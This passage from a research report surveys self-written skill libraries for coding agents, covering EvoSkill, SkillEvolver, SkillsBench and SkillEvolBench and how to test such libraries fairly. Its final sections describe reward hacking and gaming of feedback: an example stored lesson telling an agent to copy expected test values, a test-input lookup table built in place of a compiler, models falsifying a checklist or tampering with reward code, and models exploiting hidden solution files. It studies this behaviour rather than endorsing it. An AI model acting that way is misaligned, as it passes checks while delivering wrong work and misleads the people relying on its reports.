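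Current coding agents use a different format. *EvoSkill* (Alzubi, Provenzano and colleagues, 2026) describes the Agent Skills specification of 2025, which defines a skill as a folder containing a file named SKILL.md. The file gives the skill's name and a description, then instructions in ordinary language. The folder can also contain scripts and reference documents. Claude Code and several other products can read these folders.

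The date function from the first section could become a skill with this SKILL.md:

```markdown
---
name: order-dates
description: Reads the date column of an order file. Use it for any
  spreadsheet with dates such as 03/04/2025.
---
1. Run scripts/parse_dates.py on the date column.
2. If the script cannot tell day from month, look up which office or
   supplier sent the file.
3. If that does not settle it, ask the user. Do not guess.
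```

The agent loads the folder in stages. At the start of a session, it loads only the name and description into its context. If a task seems to match, the agent reads the instructions. It can then run the script without reading the code, so only the output takes up space. For an agent with 200 skills, each with a 50-token description and 2,000 tokens of instructions, the descriptions take up 10,000 tokens, whereas loading all the instructions would take 400,000.

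A Voyager skill is a single function, so everything it does has to be in code. A skill stored as a folder can also include steps that need judgement, such as finding out who sent a file. Some folders contain no code. For example, Alzubi and colleagues print a skill made up of rules for web research, which require the agent to list the possible meanings of an ambiguous term and check at least three sources before it answers.

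The two formats also differ in how an agent finds a skill. Voyager's software retrieves five functions by their embeddings and adds their full code to the model's prompt. With folders, the model reads the short descriptions and decides which skill to open, so a good skill with a poor description can go unused.

Skills written as folders of instructions also combine less reliably than skills written as code. A JavaScript function that calls another function runs it, but when one folder's instructions mention another skill, the agent may not open that skill or follow it.

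### Writing skills from failures

People write most skill folders by hand. EvoSkill tries to automate this by looking for patterns in an agent's mistakes. The agent first answers a batch of training questions. A second model, the *proposer*, reads the trajectories of failed attempts alongside the correct answers and looks for a missing ability. It proposes a new skill or a change to an existing one, and a third model writes the folder.

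The software scores the revised agent on a separate set of validation questions. It keeps a fixed number of the best versions, and a new version replaces the weakest if it scores higher. The proposer also has a log of all earlier proposals and their scores, so it can avoid repeating an idea that failed.

Alzubi and colleagues tested EvoSkill with Claude Opus 4.5 on OfficeQA, a set of 246 questions about roughly 89,000 pages of US Treasury bulletins. Accuracy rose from 60.6% to 65.8% after the system learned from 24 questions, and to 64.5% in a run with 36. Combining the distinct skills from separate runs raised it to about 68%. One skill is a procedure for checking numbers copied from tables, which EvoSkill added because it had found cases where the agent read the neighbouring cell.

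The largest gain was on SealQA, where accuracy rose from 26.6% to 38.7%. Web searches for SealQA's questions return conflicting or unhelpful results. This run produced the rules for web research. Alzubi and colleagues then gave that skill, unchanged, to an agent working on BrowseComp, another set of hard web-search questions, and accuracy rose from 43.5% to 48.8%.

That is some evidence that the skill contains more than the answers to its training questions, though the two benchmarks require similar research habits. The gain on BrowseComp is also only about seven of 128 questions, and each OfficeQA result comes from a single run. The OfficeQA validation set had just 17 questions, so one answer could move the score by nearly six points. With so few questions, EvoSkill will sometimes keep a skill that scored well by luck and discard one that works.

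### Testing a skill on a fresh agent

*SkillEvolver* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is a skill that instructs a coding agent to write and improve other skills. The method evaluates a skill by what happens when a different agent uses it, because the agent that solved the task may forget to write down some of what it knows.

The coding agent first plans four different ways to do a training task, and four fresh agents each try one. The coding agent compares the successful attempts with the failed ones and writes a skill based on what the successful agents did differently. In the second round, four more agents attempt the task with the skill installed. The coding agent uses their failures to find where the instructions are misleading or incomplete, and corrects only those parts.

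After each round, another session of the model audits the skill without seeing the coding agent's reasoning. It looks for file names and numbers copied from the training task, claims that none of the attempts support, and scripts that agents never run.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tested the method with Claude Opus 4.6 on 83 tasks from SkillsBench, which covers work such as filling in forms, editing documents and planning factory schedules. The average success rate was 29.9% without a skill, 43.6% with human-written skills, 48.2% with skills from one round of the method and 56.9% with skills from two. Including the final tests, two rounds cost $3.92 per task, $0.28 more than one round.

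The second round fixed problems in several skills. A skill for removing authors' names from papers described the right approach but left out a script it depended on. Adding the script raised success from 20% to 100%. Another skill, for planning actions in a simulated home, had correct instructions, but no agent followed them because the skill's description did not lead agents to open it. Changing only the description raised success from zero to 100%. But the new description also named the benchmark task, which would be little help to an agent facing a similar problem elsewhere.

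Refinement can also strengthen a mistake. One skill for filling in forms was developed on a medical questionnaire, where it is right to leave a box empty if the patient's description doesn't mention the subject. The skill was then tested on a court form where some boxes need an explicit "no". Agents without the skill succeeded in all four attempts, and agents with it failed all five. The second round of refinement made this mistake worse, because the agents practised on the same medical form again and the coding agent stated the rule more firmly. On an invoice task, the second round lowered success from 60% to 40% because it concentrated on one kind of error and neglected another.

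These results are better evidence about preparing for a particular task than about building a library. For each test task, the agents practised on a variant with different data but the same structure. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues did not run the method on 20 tasks that were already easy for the agent, and carried over an existing score for them. SkillEvolver also produces one skill at a time and has no procedure for organising a collection.

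### Revising skills during use

*Memento-Skills* (2026) describes an agent that writes and revises skills as it handles users' tasks. For each task, the agent retrieves a skill or writes a new one, then runs it. If the attempt succeeds, the agent raises the skill's *utility score*, a record of how useful the skill has been. If the attempt fails, the agent revises the skill's folder. *Memento-Skills* calls this a read-write loop, and the model stays frozen throughout.

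Voyager's published algorithm only adds skills, so a function that worked once can remain in the library after it starts to fail. The read-write loop lets the agent repair it. But the loop relies on the verdict after each attempt, so it has the same weakness as the self-graded memories that Asadolahi and colleagues studied. A mistaken verdict either raises the score of a skill that produced a wrong result or leads the agent to edit a skill that worked.

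All these systems rely on the model's existing ability to write and use skills. *Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents SAGE, a method that trains this ability through reinforcement learning, which changes a model's weights so that actions that earned a high reward become more likely. This SAGE is unrelated to the 2024 system of the same name, which lets memories fade.

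The agent first learns from expert examples, then trains on a chain of similar tasks. Skills it writes on one task stay in its library for the next, so the training can favour skills that prove useful later. The agent receives a reward for creating and using skills, in addition to the usual reward for completing the task.

On AppWorld, the set of tasks in simulated everyday apps, SAGE raised the rate of completed scenarios by 8.9%, with 26% fewer steps and 59% less generated text. The 2025 preprint reports that SAGE also beat ordinary reinforcement learning that started from the same expert examples, so those examples alone don't account for the gain. The researchers tested SAGE only on AppWorld and caution that other settings may need a different design.

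SAGE is a borderline case for this report, because part of what the agent learns is in the model's weights and would remain if someone emptied the skill library.

### How errors pass from one skill to another

A skill that calls another skill also takes on its mistakes. For example, any skill that calls craftWoodenPlanks, a function in Voyager's library, inherits an error that occurs when the player has no log. The function checks the player's inventory for a log and records the type of wood. If there is no log, it calls another skill to fetch one but never updates the record. The record is still empty when the function uses it to choose the matching type of plank, so the crafting step fails.

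The function works whenever the player already has a log, which is presumably why it passed the critic. The critic checks the result of only one run, and its check doesn't show what the program would do in another situation. Any later skill that calls craftWoodenPlanks when the player has no log will fail. If the agent retries, the same code succeeds because the log from the first attempt is in the inventory, so the error is easy to mistake for bad luck.

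The skill for smelting iron has a different weakness. If it finds no space for the furnace, it reports the problem in the game's chat but then ends normally. A program for an iron pickaxe that called it would continue without any ingots, and the next message would be that the player needs more iron. GPT-4 might then rewrite the pickaxe program, even though that program was correct. A mistake is harder to trace when more layers separate it from its first visible effect.

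A rough calculation shows why small error rates matter. If a share $q$ of the skills in a library are faulty, and a new program depends on $n$ of them chosen independently, the chance that at least one is faulty is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

Smyth and Suglia provide one estimate of $q$. They gave the critic screenshots of 50 attempts to build structures such as walls and pyramids. It accepted 20, of which 18 had succeeded. If one in ten accepted skills were faulty, a program that used five of them would have a 41% chance of including a faulty one. The sample is small, however. Both of the wrongly accepted attempts were pyramids, and collecting tasks are easier to check than buildings, so the rate for Voyager's own library may well be lower. A fault also does no harm in a program that never triggers it.

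Skills that call the same shared skill can also fail together. Suppose the company's agent has ten skills that call the date function, including one that calculates delivery deadlines and another that checks them. If the function confuses day and month, both will use the same wrong date and the check will pass. A security flaw in a shared skill could likewise affect every skill that calls it.

Composition does make repairs easier. Correcting the date function corrects all ten skills at once, provided they call it and don't contain their own copies. But a repair can also cause new errors. For example, if the agent changes the function to return a blank for an ambiguous date instead of stopping with an error, a billing skill that relied on the error may start sending invoices without dates. Testing the date function alone would not reveal this problem.

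Written instructions give an agent more room than code does to recover from a mistake in a skill. In one of the skill folders that Alzubi and colleagues print, the instructions refer to a script called analyze_timeseries.py, but the file is listed as analysis.py. This may only be a slip in the paper's appendix. If the real folder has it too, an agent would probably notice that the file is missing, look in the folder and run the right one. A JavaScript function that called a skill by the wrong name would fail.

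## Testing whether self-written notes and skills help

In one 2026 test on tasks from SkillsBench, skills written by SkillEvolver raised an agent's success rate from 30% to 57%. In another test on SkillsBench tasks, agents that wrote their own skills did worse than agents without skills. The results are compatible because the agents had seen very different things before they wrote their skills.

### What a fair test compares

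A fair test runs the same agent, with the same model and limits, in at least four conditions:

| Condition | What the agent has | What it helps to measure |
|---|---|---|
| No artifacts | Only the task | The starting point |
| Raw trajectories | Records of its earlier attempts | Whether experience helps at all |
| Self-written artifacts | Notes or skills it wrote from those attempts | Whether the writing adds anything |
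| Curated skills | Skills written or checked by people | How much a good skill could help |

The test should include a condition in which the agent reads its raw trajectories, because an agent can benefit from experience without benefiting from its own summary of it. On ALFWorld, agents that read their old trajectories did much better than agents that read lessons drawn from them. Notes also make the model's input longer, so a careful test includes a condition with other text of the same length. Zhao and colleagues did this by lengthening an agent's general instructions.

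The conditions should have equal numbers of attempts or equal budgets, and the budget has to include the cost of learning. If a library costs $L$ to build, and the agent then spends $c$ on each of $N$ tasks, the cost per task is

$$c + \frac{L}{N}$$

Suppose an agent without a library costs $1.00 per task, and a library costs $300 to build and raises the running cost to $1.10. Over 100 tasks, the agent with the library costs $4.10 per task, so a fair comparison is with an agent that has no library but can try each task four times, provided there is a way to pick out a successful attempt. Over 3,000 tasks, the cost with the library falls to $1.20 per task, which would pay for little more than one attempt without it.

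The library should stay frozen during the test. If the agent keeps adding to it, the result on the fiftieth task depends on the previous 49, and feedback from one test task can enter the notes used for the next. Testing an agent while it learns is also useful, but it measures how quickly the agent adapts rather than how much its library helps.

The test needs new tasks, some of which should differ from the practice tasks in ways that matter. For example, a test with only British files would not expose the date-format agent's over-broad lesson. Repeating the old tasks with the finished library is also useful, because it can reveal whether later entries have broken something that used to work.

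### How many tasks a test needs

Suppose the company tries its agent on 100 new tasks, once with the library and once without:

| | Succeeds without the library | Fails without the library |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds with the library | 48 | 12 |
| Fails with the library | 7 | 33 |

The library raises success from 55% to 60%. On 81 tasks the result was the same either way, so only the other 19 can show which version is better. If the library made no difference, each of these 19 would be equally likely to favour either version, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 7, in either direction, is

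$$p = 2\sum_{k=12}^{19}\binom{19}{k}\left(\tfrac12\right)^{19} = \frac{2\times 94{,}184}{524{,}288}\approx 0.36$$

This calculation is the exact form of McNemar's test. A library with no effect would produce a split at least this uneven more than a third of the time, so the five-point gain is weak evidence that the library helps. The result doesn't show that the library is useless either, because an approximate 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from −3.5 to +13.5 points.

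With 19 differing tasks, a split of 15 to 4 would give a *p* of about 0.02. Alternatively, the company could run more tasks. If the proportions stayed the same over 400 tasks, the split would be 48 to 28, with a *p* of about 0.03.

Repeating each task five times reduces the random variation between runs, but 100 tasks run five times don't count as 500 independent tasks, because all five attempts share whatever makes that task easy or hard. The tester should average the attempts at each task before comparing the versions. The result also applies to only one library. The same agent might have written a different one if the practice tasks had come in another order, and LUCID's gain over self-graded memory was twice as large in one order as in the other. To support a claim about a method of writing skills, the tester therefore has to test several libraries written with it.

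### Skills written before the first attempt

*SkillsBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on professional tasks such as analysing flood risk and comparing investment funds' official filings. A program checks each result. In the June 2026 version, which has 87 tasks, curated skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5% across 18 combinations of model and agent software.

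On three of these combinations, they also tested self-written skills. One session of the agent read the task, looked at its files and wrote skills, with instructions not to solve the task. A fresh session then attempted the task with those skills installed, and the first session got no feedback on whether they worked.

| Agent | No skills | Self-written skills | Curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
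| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

Self-written skills lowered success by 8.1 to 11.5 points, while curated skills raised it by 18.2 to 24.8.

The February 2026 version reported a much smaller loss, an average of 1.3 points over five combinations. Results ranged from a loss of 5.6 points with GPT-5.2 to a gain of 1.4 with Claude Opus 4.6. In that version, the agent wrote its advice and then solved the task in the same session. The models and some of the tasks also changed between versions, so the larger loss in June doesn't show that newer models write worse skills.

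To look for causes, Li and colleagues read a few attempts, selected from cases where the conditions gave very different results. Some self-written skills contained confident mistakes. One contained the claim that the coordinates in a 3D scan were in millimetres, and both attempts that relied on it reported a mass wrong by a factor of 1,000. The curated skill included a warning against this assumption. The maintainers later changed the checking program to accept the millimetre interpretation as well, so the task may have been ambiguous.

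In a Claude Code run, the agent produced a correct 3D file while preparing the skill, but left it in a temporary folder because it had been told not to solve the task. The run ended before the second session, which was meant for the task itself, produced anything.

In 10 of the 12 Codex and Gemini attempts that the researchers examined, the agent never opened or mentioned the skills. This explains why the skills didn't help, but not why success fell by 11 points, since an agent that ignores its skills should do about as well as an agent without any. Either the skills did more harm in the attempts that nobody examined, or the two sets of runs differed in some other way. Missing runs can't explain the drop, because the three losses would still be between about 7 and 10 points even if all of those runs had succeeded. On Claude Code, the runs with self-written skills also used a higher reasoning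 setting than the runs without skills, so that comparison isn't exact.

The June result is therefore better evidence about this whole procedure than about the quality of the skills. It is still a reason for caution about having an agent write skills in advance and installing them untested.

Bek, Bok and Sun (2026) found in *Knowledge or Calculator?* that self-written skills had almost no effect on agents' performance in investment tasks. The agents built portfolios, estimated losses under stress and extracted figures from company accounts. Each answer received a score, normally between 0 and 1. Averaged over eight models, the score was 0.366 without skills, 0.371 with self-written skills and 0.528 with curated ones. The 0.005 gain from self-written skills had a 95% confidence interval from −0.002 to 0.011.

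Here too, the agent wrote its skills before answering and received no verdict on them. It also had to write them within the same limit of 12 turns that it had for the task. An earlier paper by the same three researchers, *FinSkillBench* (2026), reports the same 17,820 attempts, so the two papers amount to one experiment. (They disagree about the temperature setting, which is 0 in one and 0.7 in the other.)

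In a smaller follow-up with four models, Bek and colleagues removed a limit that had cut off long documents. Self-written skills then raised the score by 0.039 (interval 0.015 to 0.064). Writing down a procedure in advance can evidently help a little when the agent can read all of it.

### Why curated skills did so much better

The gap between 0.371 and 0.528 exaggerates how much better people are at writing instructions. The curated packages in the investment study included tested programs for the calculations, whereas the self-written skills were documents only. Bek and colleagues therefore tested the two parts separately:

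| What the agent had | Average score |
|---|---|
| No skills | 0.366 |
| Self-written documents | 0.371 |
| Curated documents only | 0.422 |
| Programs only | 0.561 |
| Curated documents and programs | 0.528 |

In a like-for-like comparison, documents written by people outperformed documents written by agents by about 0.05. The programs helped far more. Agents with both documents and programs did slightly worse than agents with only programs, probably in part because finding and reading the documents used up turns.

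Some of the remaining advantage came from telling agents how to word their answers. In one task, the agent had to name the main risks in a portfolio, and the scoring program accepted only four exact labels, which were all listed in the curated document. After the researchers corrected the scoring, the gain from curated skills on this task fell from 0.376 to 0.079 across the six models that ran properly. Correcting all the affected tasks lowered the overall gain for those models much less, from 0.218 to 0.192.

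SkillsBench has a similar problem. Some of its most successful curated skills stated the file format or mathematical property that the checking program tested for. This knowledge is useful if a real client has the same requirement, but it isn't general expertise.

Li and colleagues also chose conditions in which curated skills were likely to help. Their guidelines told reviewers to reject tasks that agents could solve without procedural guidance, and they took the skills from the top quarter by quality. The benchmark's skills averaged 10.1 on a 12-point scale, compared with 6.2 for publicly available ones. Even so, curated skills lowered the average success rate on 13 of the 87 tasks. Some of these skills led agents to use an elaborate method where a simple one would have worked, or software they couldn't debug. The results for curated skills are therefore closer to a best case than to what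 a user should expect from a skill found online.

### Skills written after practice

In both of these experiments, the agent wrote before it had tried anything. *SkillEvolBench* (Lei, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested skills written from experience, with nearly all the controls described above. Its 180 tasks are divided into 30 families of six, and the tasks in each family share a procedure. In one family, for example, the agent has to collect a complete set of records from a web service that returns them one page at a time.

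The agent first attempts three tasks from each family. After an attempt, a separate model call can write or revise a skill, using a summary of the trajectory and detailed feedback from the checking program. The library then stays unchanged while the agent attempts the other three tasks. One places the familiar problem inside a broader request, one includes a shortcut that would pass a superficial check, and one requires several skills together.

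The table shows the change in success on these new tasks compared with the same agents without skills, averaged over ten models. The figure for raw trajectories comes from comparing the published averages.

| Condition | Change on new tasks |
|---|---|
| Raw trajectories from the same family | +2.9 points |
| Skill written before any attempt | −2.6 points |
| Self-written skills, revised only after failures | −2.6 points |
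| Self-written skills, revised after every attempt | +0.4 points |
| Curated skills, fixed | −2.4 points |
| Curated skills, revised after every attempt | +0.8 points |

None of the conditions made a large difference. Each model was tested on 90 new tasks, so a gain of 0.4 points is four more successes in 900 attempts, and the 2.9-point gain from raw trajectories is about 26 more. Raw trajectories did best, as they had on ALFWorld.

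The curated skills did badly here because Lei and colleagues deliberately made them incomplete. Each one covered the basic case and left gaps for the agent to fill from experience. "Curated" skills can therefore be polished in one benchmark and rough drafts in another.

Agents did better when they revised their skills after every attempt than when they did so only after failures. This seems to conflict with the experiments by Zhang, Lin and colleagues, in which repeated updates damaged the lessons. But the agents here had at most three attempts to learn from when revising a skill, while those experiments ran for many more updates, so a few early revisions may help even if hundreds do harm.

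Testing the skills only on the practice tasks would have been misleading. With skills revised after failures, success rose by an average of 4.0 points on repeats of those tasks but fell on new ones. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 10.0 points on the repeats and lost 5.6 on the new tasks.

Results also varied by type of new task. When agents revised their skills after every attempt, average success rose by about 2 points on the broader requests and on the tasks that combined skills, but fell by nearly 3 points on the tasks with a shortcut. These changes amount to between five and eight attempts out of 300, so they may be due to chance. When agents revised their skills only after failures, success on the shortcut tasks fell by 5.3 points.

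Larger libraries didn't help. In one version, every revision had to add or update a script, template or reference file. The self-written libraries grew, but success on new tasks ended 1.1 points below that of agents without skills. Gemini 3 Flash fell from 35.6% to 27.8%.

The benefit also depended on the model. Across nine kinds of stored experience, Claude Opus 4.5 gained an average of 2.7 points on new tasks and GPT-5.4 gained 2.2, while Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 3.7. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) suggests one reason. Its agents maintain their skills while working through five sequences of 100 related tasks that become harder. Less capable models built larger and more fragmented collections, with many skills that fitted only one task. The researchers say stronger models benefited more reliably from maintaining skills.

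On average, though, agents that kept explicit skills did about as well as agents that had their earlier work and feedback in context. Explicit skills helped mainly on tasks with a reusable procedure or a precise output format. In an online discussion of the paper, the researchers added that retrieving past trajectories did worse in preliminary tests than keeping the earlier work in context. The value of raw experience as an alternative to explicit skills therefore depends partly on how the agent gets access to it.

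### Why SkillEvolver's gains can also be real

The experiments differ in what the model had seen when it wrote the skill and in what the agent had to do afterwards:

| Experiment | What the model had seen | Test task | Change from no skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillsBench, February 2026 | The task, before any attempt | The same task | −1.3 points |
| SkillsBench, June 2026 | The task and its files, before any attempt | The same task | −8.1 to −11.5 points |
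| Investment study | The task, before any verdict | The same task | +0.5 points |
| SkillEvolBench | One attempt at each of three related tasks, with feedback | A harder related task | −2.6 or +0.4 points |
| SkillEvolver | Eight scored attempts at a variant of the task | The same kind of task with different data | +27 points |

In the first three experiments, the model wrote skills mainly from its existing knowledge. The agent that used them ran on the same model, so it already had that knowledge. Writing it down can organise it, but can also commit the agent to a wrong guess. For instance, before its first attempt at orders.csv, the date-format agent might write a skill that reads the month first. After the company's test fails, the agent has new information about the file, and a skill that includes it can help.

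The agents in SkillEvolBench also received feedback, so feedback alone doesn't explain SkillEvolver's success. Another difference is that SkillEvolver tests its draft skill on fresh agents in a second round, whereas skills in SkillEvolBench were accepted without a separate test. The second round accounts for part of SkillEvolver's gain, although it also supplied four more practice attempts.

The experiments also differed in how closely the test tasks resembled the practice tasks. SkillEvolBench was designed to make the test tasks harder than the practice tasks, while SkillEvolver's test tasks had the same structure as the ones it practised on. None of these experiments varied the factors one at a time, so they don't show how much each contributed.

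A gain as large as SkillEvolver's could also mean that test answers reached the agent during practice. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues consider the practice variant's tests and reference solutions fair to learn from, but they restricted which files the agent could open and kept the final test separate. They also deleted the human-written skill from the practice environment and audited each new skill for copied details.

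These precautions make it unlikely that SkillEvolver simply copied the answers. They are stronger than those in the June SkillsBench experiment, where the clearest success for a self-written skill came from leaked answers. The agent wrote that skill in the environment where it would be tested, and the skill listed the exact faulty components of a web page and every identifier the checking program looked for. With this skill, the agent always succeeded on a task that it always failed with the curated skill.

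But such precautions don't make the test task less similar to the practice task, so SkillEvolver's lead over human-written skills (57% to 44%) doesn't show that it writes better general skills than people do. SkillsBench required its human contributors to write for a whole class of tasks and to leave out anything specific to the test, whereas SkillEvolver wrote its skills after practicing on a task structured like the test task.

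### What to measure besides success

A library that raises the success rate may still not be worth the money. In the invented example, the agent without the library costs $1.00 per task and succeeds 55% of the time, or $1.82 per solved task. With the library, over 3,000 tasks, it costs $1.20 per task and succeeds 60% of the time, or $2.00 per solved task. Whether five more successes per hundred tasks justify the extra cost depends on how much a failure costs the company.

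Skills can increase or reduce the tokens and time an agent uses. In the investment study, writing skills during the task doubled the typical number of tokens per attempt, from about 20,000 to 40,000. Curated skills raised it only to about 22,500 and cut the typical time from 60 seconds to 50. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues likewise report that agents with SkillEvolver's finished skills used fewer tokens and less time. A builder should therefore record the tokens and time used to write a skill separately from those used when applying it.

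Testers should score transfer separately for each kind of change, such as a new supplier or a broader request, because an average over familiar and unfamiliar tasks depends mostly on how many of each they included.

If an agent will carry out a whole process, the test should cover all of it. Bek and colleagues had GPT-4.1, with curated skills, take a client's investment rules through nine stages to a finished portfolio. All 33 portfolios followed the rules when every stage received correct inputs, but none did when each stage worked from the agent's own earlier output. The later checks on risk and compliance still received perfect scores, because the agent had recorded the rules wrongly at the first stage and the later stages checked the portfolio against that faulty record. The researchers found the failure only because they compared the final portfolio with the client's original rules.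 They tested one model with one set of rules, so the study doesn't show how common the problem is.

The builder should also count the tasks that worked before and now fail. In the invented example, the library raised the average by five points, but the agent failed 7 of the 55 tasks it had solved without the library. Some of those failures may be random, so the builder should repeat all seven tasks several times with and without the library. If a task keeps failing only when the library is present, a record of which skills the agent opened will usually narrow down the cause. These tests are worth repeating as the library grows, because in Hippo's 450-task experiment, the methods that only accumulated lessons helped at first and did harm later. Checking whether the agent has begun to behave less safely requires separate tests, since a success rate doesn't measure that.

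## When stored lessons teach the agent to game its feedback

Suppose the date-format agent fails the company's test three times. It then opens the test file, sees which dates the test expects, and writes a script that returns exactly those dates. The test passes, and the agent stores a lesson:

> When a date test fails, read the expected values in the test file and return them.

From then on its scripts pass their tests and its measured success rate rises, but the company's orders have the wrong dates.

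Coding agents already game their feedback without any memory. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was supposed to build a compiler and instead produced a 2,900-line lookup table of the test inputs. That trick worked for only one program, but an agent that stores a trick as a lesson can reuse it on every later task.

### Two meanings of in-context reward hacking

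Researchers use "reward hacking" for two different problems. In the first, the proxy reward rises while the thing it is supposed to measure stalls or gets worse. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) uses the term this way. In the second, the proxy reward rises with harmful side effects. The same paper attributes this usage to a separate 2024 paper by Alexander Pan and others, in which a model kept rewriting tweets to increase engagement and the tweets became more toxic. The tweets may really have been more engaging, so the harm was to something the score didn't measure.

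The two problems need different checks. Measuring essay quality more carefully will show that an essay-scoring program is wrong, but toxicity has to be measured separately, because even a more careful measure of engagement won't detect it.

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, writes the case of a misleading score as a pair of inequalities. After $t$ rounds of feedback, let $\hat J_t$ be the agent's average score from the evaluator and $J_t$ the average real quality of its work. Trouble shows when another round raises the score and lowers the quality:

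$$\hat J_{t+1} - \hat J_t > 0 \quad\text{while}\quad J_{t+1} - J_t < 0$$

Wahi doesn't treat this as a complete definition, because an exploit can also raise the score without changing quality. Scoring errors cause harm only when they favour some answers over others. If an evaluator inflates every score by the same amount, the best answer still gets the highest score.

A small example from Wahi has five possible answers:

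| Answer | Chance that the model writes it | Real quality | Evaluator's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| B | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| C | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| D | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| E | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The evaluator is nearly right about the common answers and badly wrong about the two rare ones. Suppose the model writes several drafts and submits the one with the highest score. The averages work out as follows:

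| Number of drafts | Average score | Average real quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

With eight drafts, the model usually submits answer C, and the evaluator works as intended. With a thousand, it nearly always submits answer E. Someone who checked the evaluator on ordinary answers would have found it accurate. Real evaluators may not produce this curve. An agent that learns from notes doesn't choose among a thousand drafts, but each round of feedback gives it another chance to come across one of the evaluator's rare mistakes.

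### Revising essays to please a judge

Pan and colleagues looked for misleading scores when a model edited 23 human-written college application essays. One copy of the model judged each essay, scoring it from 1 to 10 for grammar and punctuation, depth of ideas, vividness of detail, style, and overall quality, and gave written advice. A second copy then revised the essay, and the two repeated this process for five rounds. GPT-3.5 played both roles in one set of runs and GPT-4 in another.

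The researchers also hired 23 people with a background in the humanities to score the essays by the same criteria. Three of them scored each version without seeing the judge's advice, and nobody saw two versions from the same series of revisions.

With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the readers'. At the last revision, the readers' scores fell while the judge's stayed high. The two sets of scores agreed only on grammar and punctuation, where both rose steadily. On the other qualities, the readers' scores either stopped rising after the first revision or fell over the last few.

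To check whether GPT-3.5 was simply a poor judge of essays, the researchers had another copy of the model score each version without the earlier drafts or advice. Those scores stayed close to the readers', so the model's scoring went wrong when it had the conversation in its context, not whenever it scored an essay.

The researchers also varied whether each copy, the judge and the author, saw one or three previous rounds of the conversation. When both saw the same number of rounds, the judge's scores diverged from the readers' scores, and more so with three rounds than with one. When they saw different numbers of rounds, the gap was no longer statistically significant, though with only 23 essays in each setting, a small gap could have gone undetected.

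Pan and colleagues suggest that the judge and author are vulnerable to the same shortcuts because they are the same model. But the copy that read each essay fresh was also the same model, so the shared history must contribute something too. Perhaps the judge raises the score when the history shows that the author followed its advice, but the experiment didn't test this. If the effect carries over to agents with memory, an evaluator that reads the agent's reflections alongside its new attempt may judge less accurately than one that reads only the attempt.

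### Falsifying a checklist after low rewards

Nobody in the essay study rewarded the author for cheating. McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024), in *Honesty to Subterfuge*, tested what happens when only cheating pays. In one of their simulated tasks, a user asks the model to confirm that everyone completed a checklist before an expensive experiment began. Some items were the model's own responsibility and remain undone, and it is now too late to do them. The model receives a reward of 1 if it reports that the checklist is complete and −1 if it reports the truth. (The paper's main text describes the cheating more strictly, as editing the checklist to hide the undone items.)

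When the model got a low reward, the software showed it the reward and asked it to reflect on how to do better. The model then tried again with its earlier attempts and reflections in context. The loop is much like Reflexion's, except that the reward favours lying.

GPT-4o-mini never falsified the checklist in 10,240 single attempts, while GPT-4o did so in 0.2% of single attempts and o1-mini in 1.1%. When the models could reflect and retry, GPT-4o-mini falsified it in 2% of 512 sequences, and the rate for the other models rose as high as 97%.

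The extra attempts don't explain the difference. If an event never happens in 10,240 attempts, its true rate is probably below 0.03% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). A sequence of ten independent attempts at that rate would include a falsified checklist at most

$$1-(1-0.0003)^{10}\approx 0.3\%$$

of the time, well below the observed 2%.

The experiment provides less evidence about the role of the written reflection, because it had no condition in which the model saw its reward and retried without reflecting. A reward of −1 for an honest report is a strong hint even without reflection. The reflections also weren't all plans to deceive. McKee-Reid and colleagues note that in many attempts the model was less coherently deceptive than in their printed examples, and that it sometimes tried to do the missing work instead. In one of the printed examples, the model writes a plan to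 lie and then carries it out, but the researchers had already fine-tuned that model on easier tasks of the same kind.

The most serious task gave the model access to the code that calculated its reward. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4o-mini succeeded in tampering with it, however often it reflected. After fine-tuning on its own successful cheating in the easier tasks, GPT-4o-mini tampered with the code in a few cases, in two of three training runs. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so those cases don't show a frozen model learning from its context.

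McKee-Reid and colleagues acknowledge that all the high rewards in these tasks required cheating. Their results show that a model can find a way to cheat when only cheating earns a high reward, but not how often it would cheat if honest work were also rewarded. They point out that an earlier study of the same tasks found similar behaviour with a more realistic reward, but that study trained the models' weights, so it doesn't answer the question for frozen models either.

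### Why capability reduced the problem in one study and increased it in the other

GPT-4's essay scores stayed closer to the readers' than GPT-3.5's did, and the readers' scores rose over GPT-4's later revisions. In the checklist task, more capable models cheated more often and started after fewer reflections. These results are compatible because a more capable model is better at both honest work and finding exploits.

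In the essay study, the model could earn a good score through honest work, without having to discover a trick. The scores diverged because the author and the judge were copies of the same model and both missed certain mistakes. A better model makes fewer of those mistakes. But GPT-4 replaced GPT-3.5 as both author and judge, so the study can't show whether the improvement came from better writing or better judging.

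In the checklist task, every model faced the same evaluator, and an honest report earned −1 however capable the model was. Greater capability could therefore improve a model's score only by helping it find and carry out the deception.

If this explanation is right, a model should cheat more when the honest route is harder for it. Some evidence from newer models supports this. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) gave five models Wordle, the Tower of Hanoi and a sliding-tile puzzle to solve. They hid a file with the solution in a folder the models could search, and they planted a bug in each game's code. As they made the puzzles harder, most of the models exploited the file or the bug more often.

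In the SpecBench experiments by Zhao and colleagues, coding agents built 30 programs, ranging from a small file parser to an operating-system kernel. Nearly all the agents passed nearly all the tests they could see. On hidden tests that required the same features to work together, weaker models failed far more often than stronger ones, but even the strongest did worse than on the visible tests. Longer searches for a better program didn't reliably close the gap.

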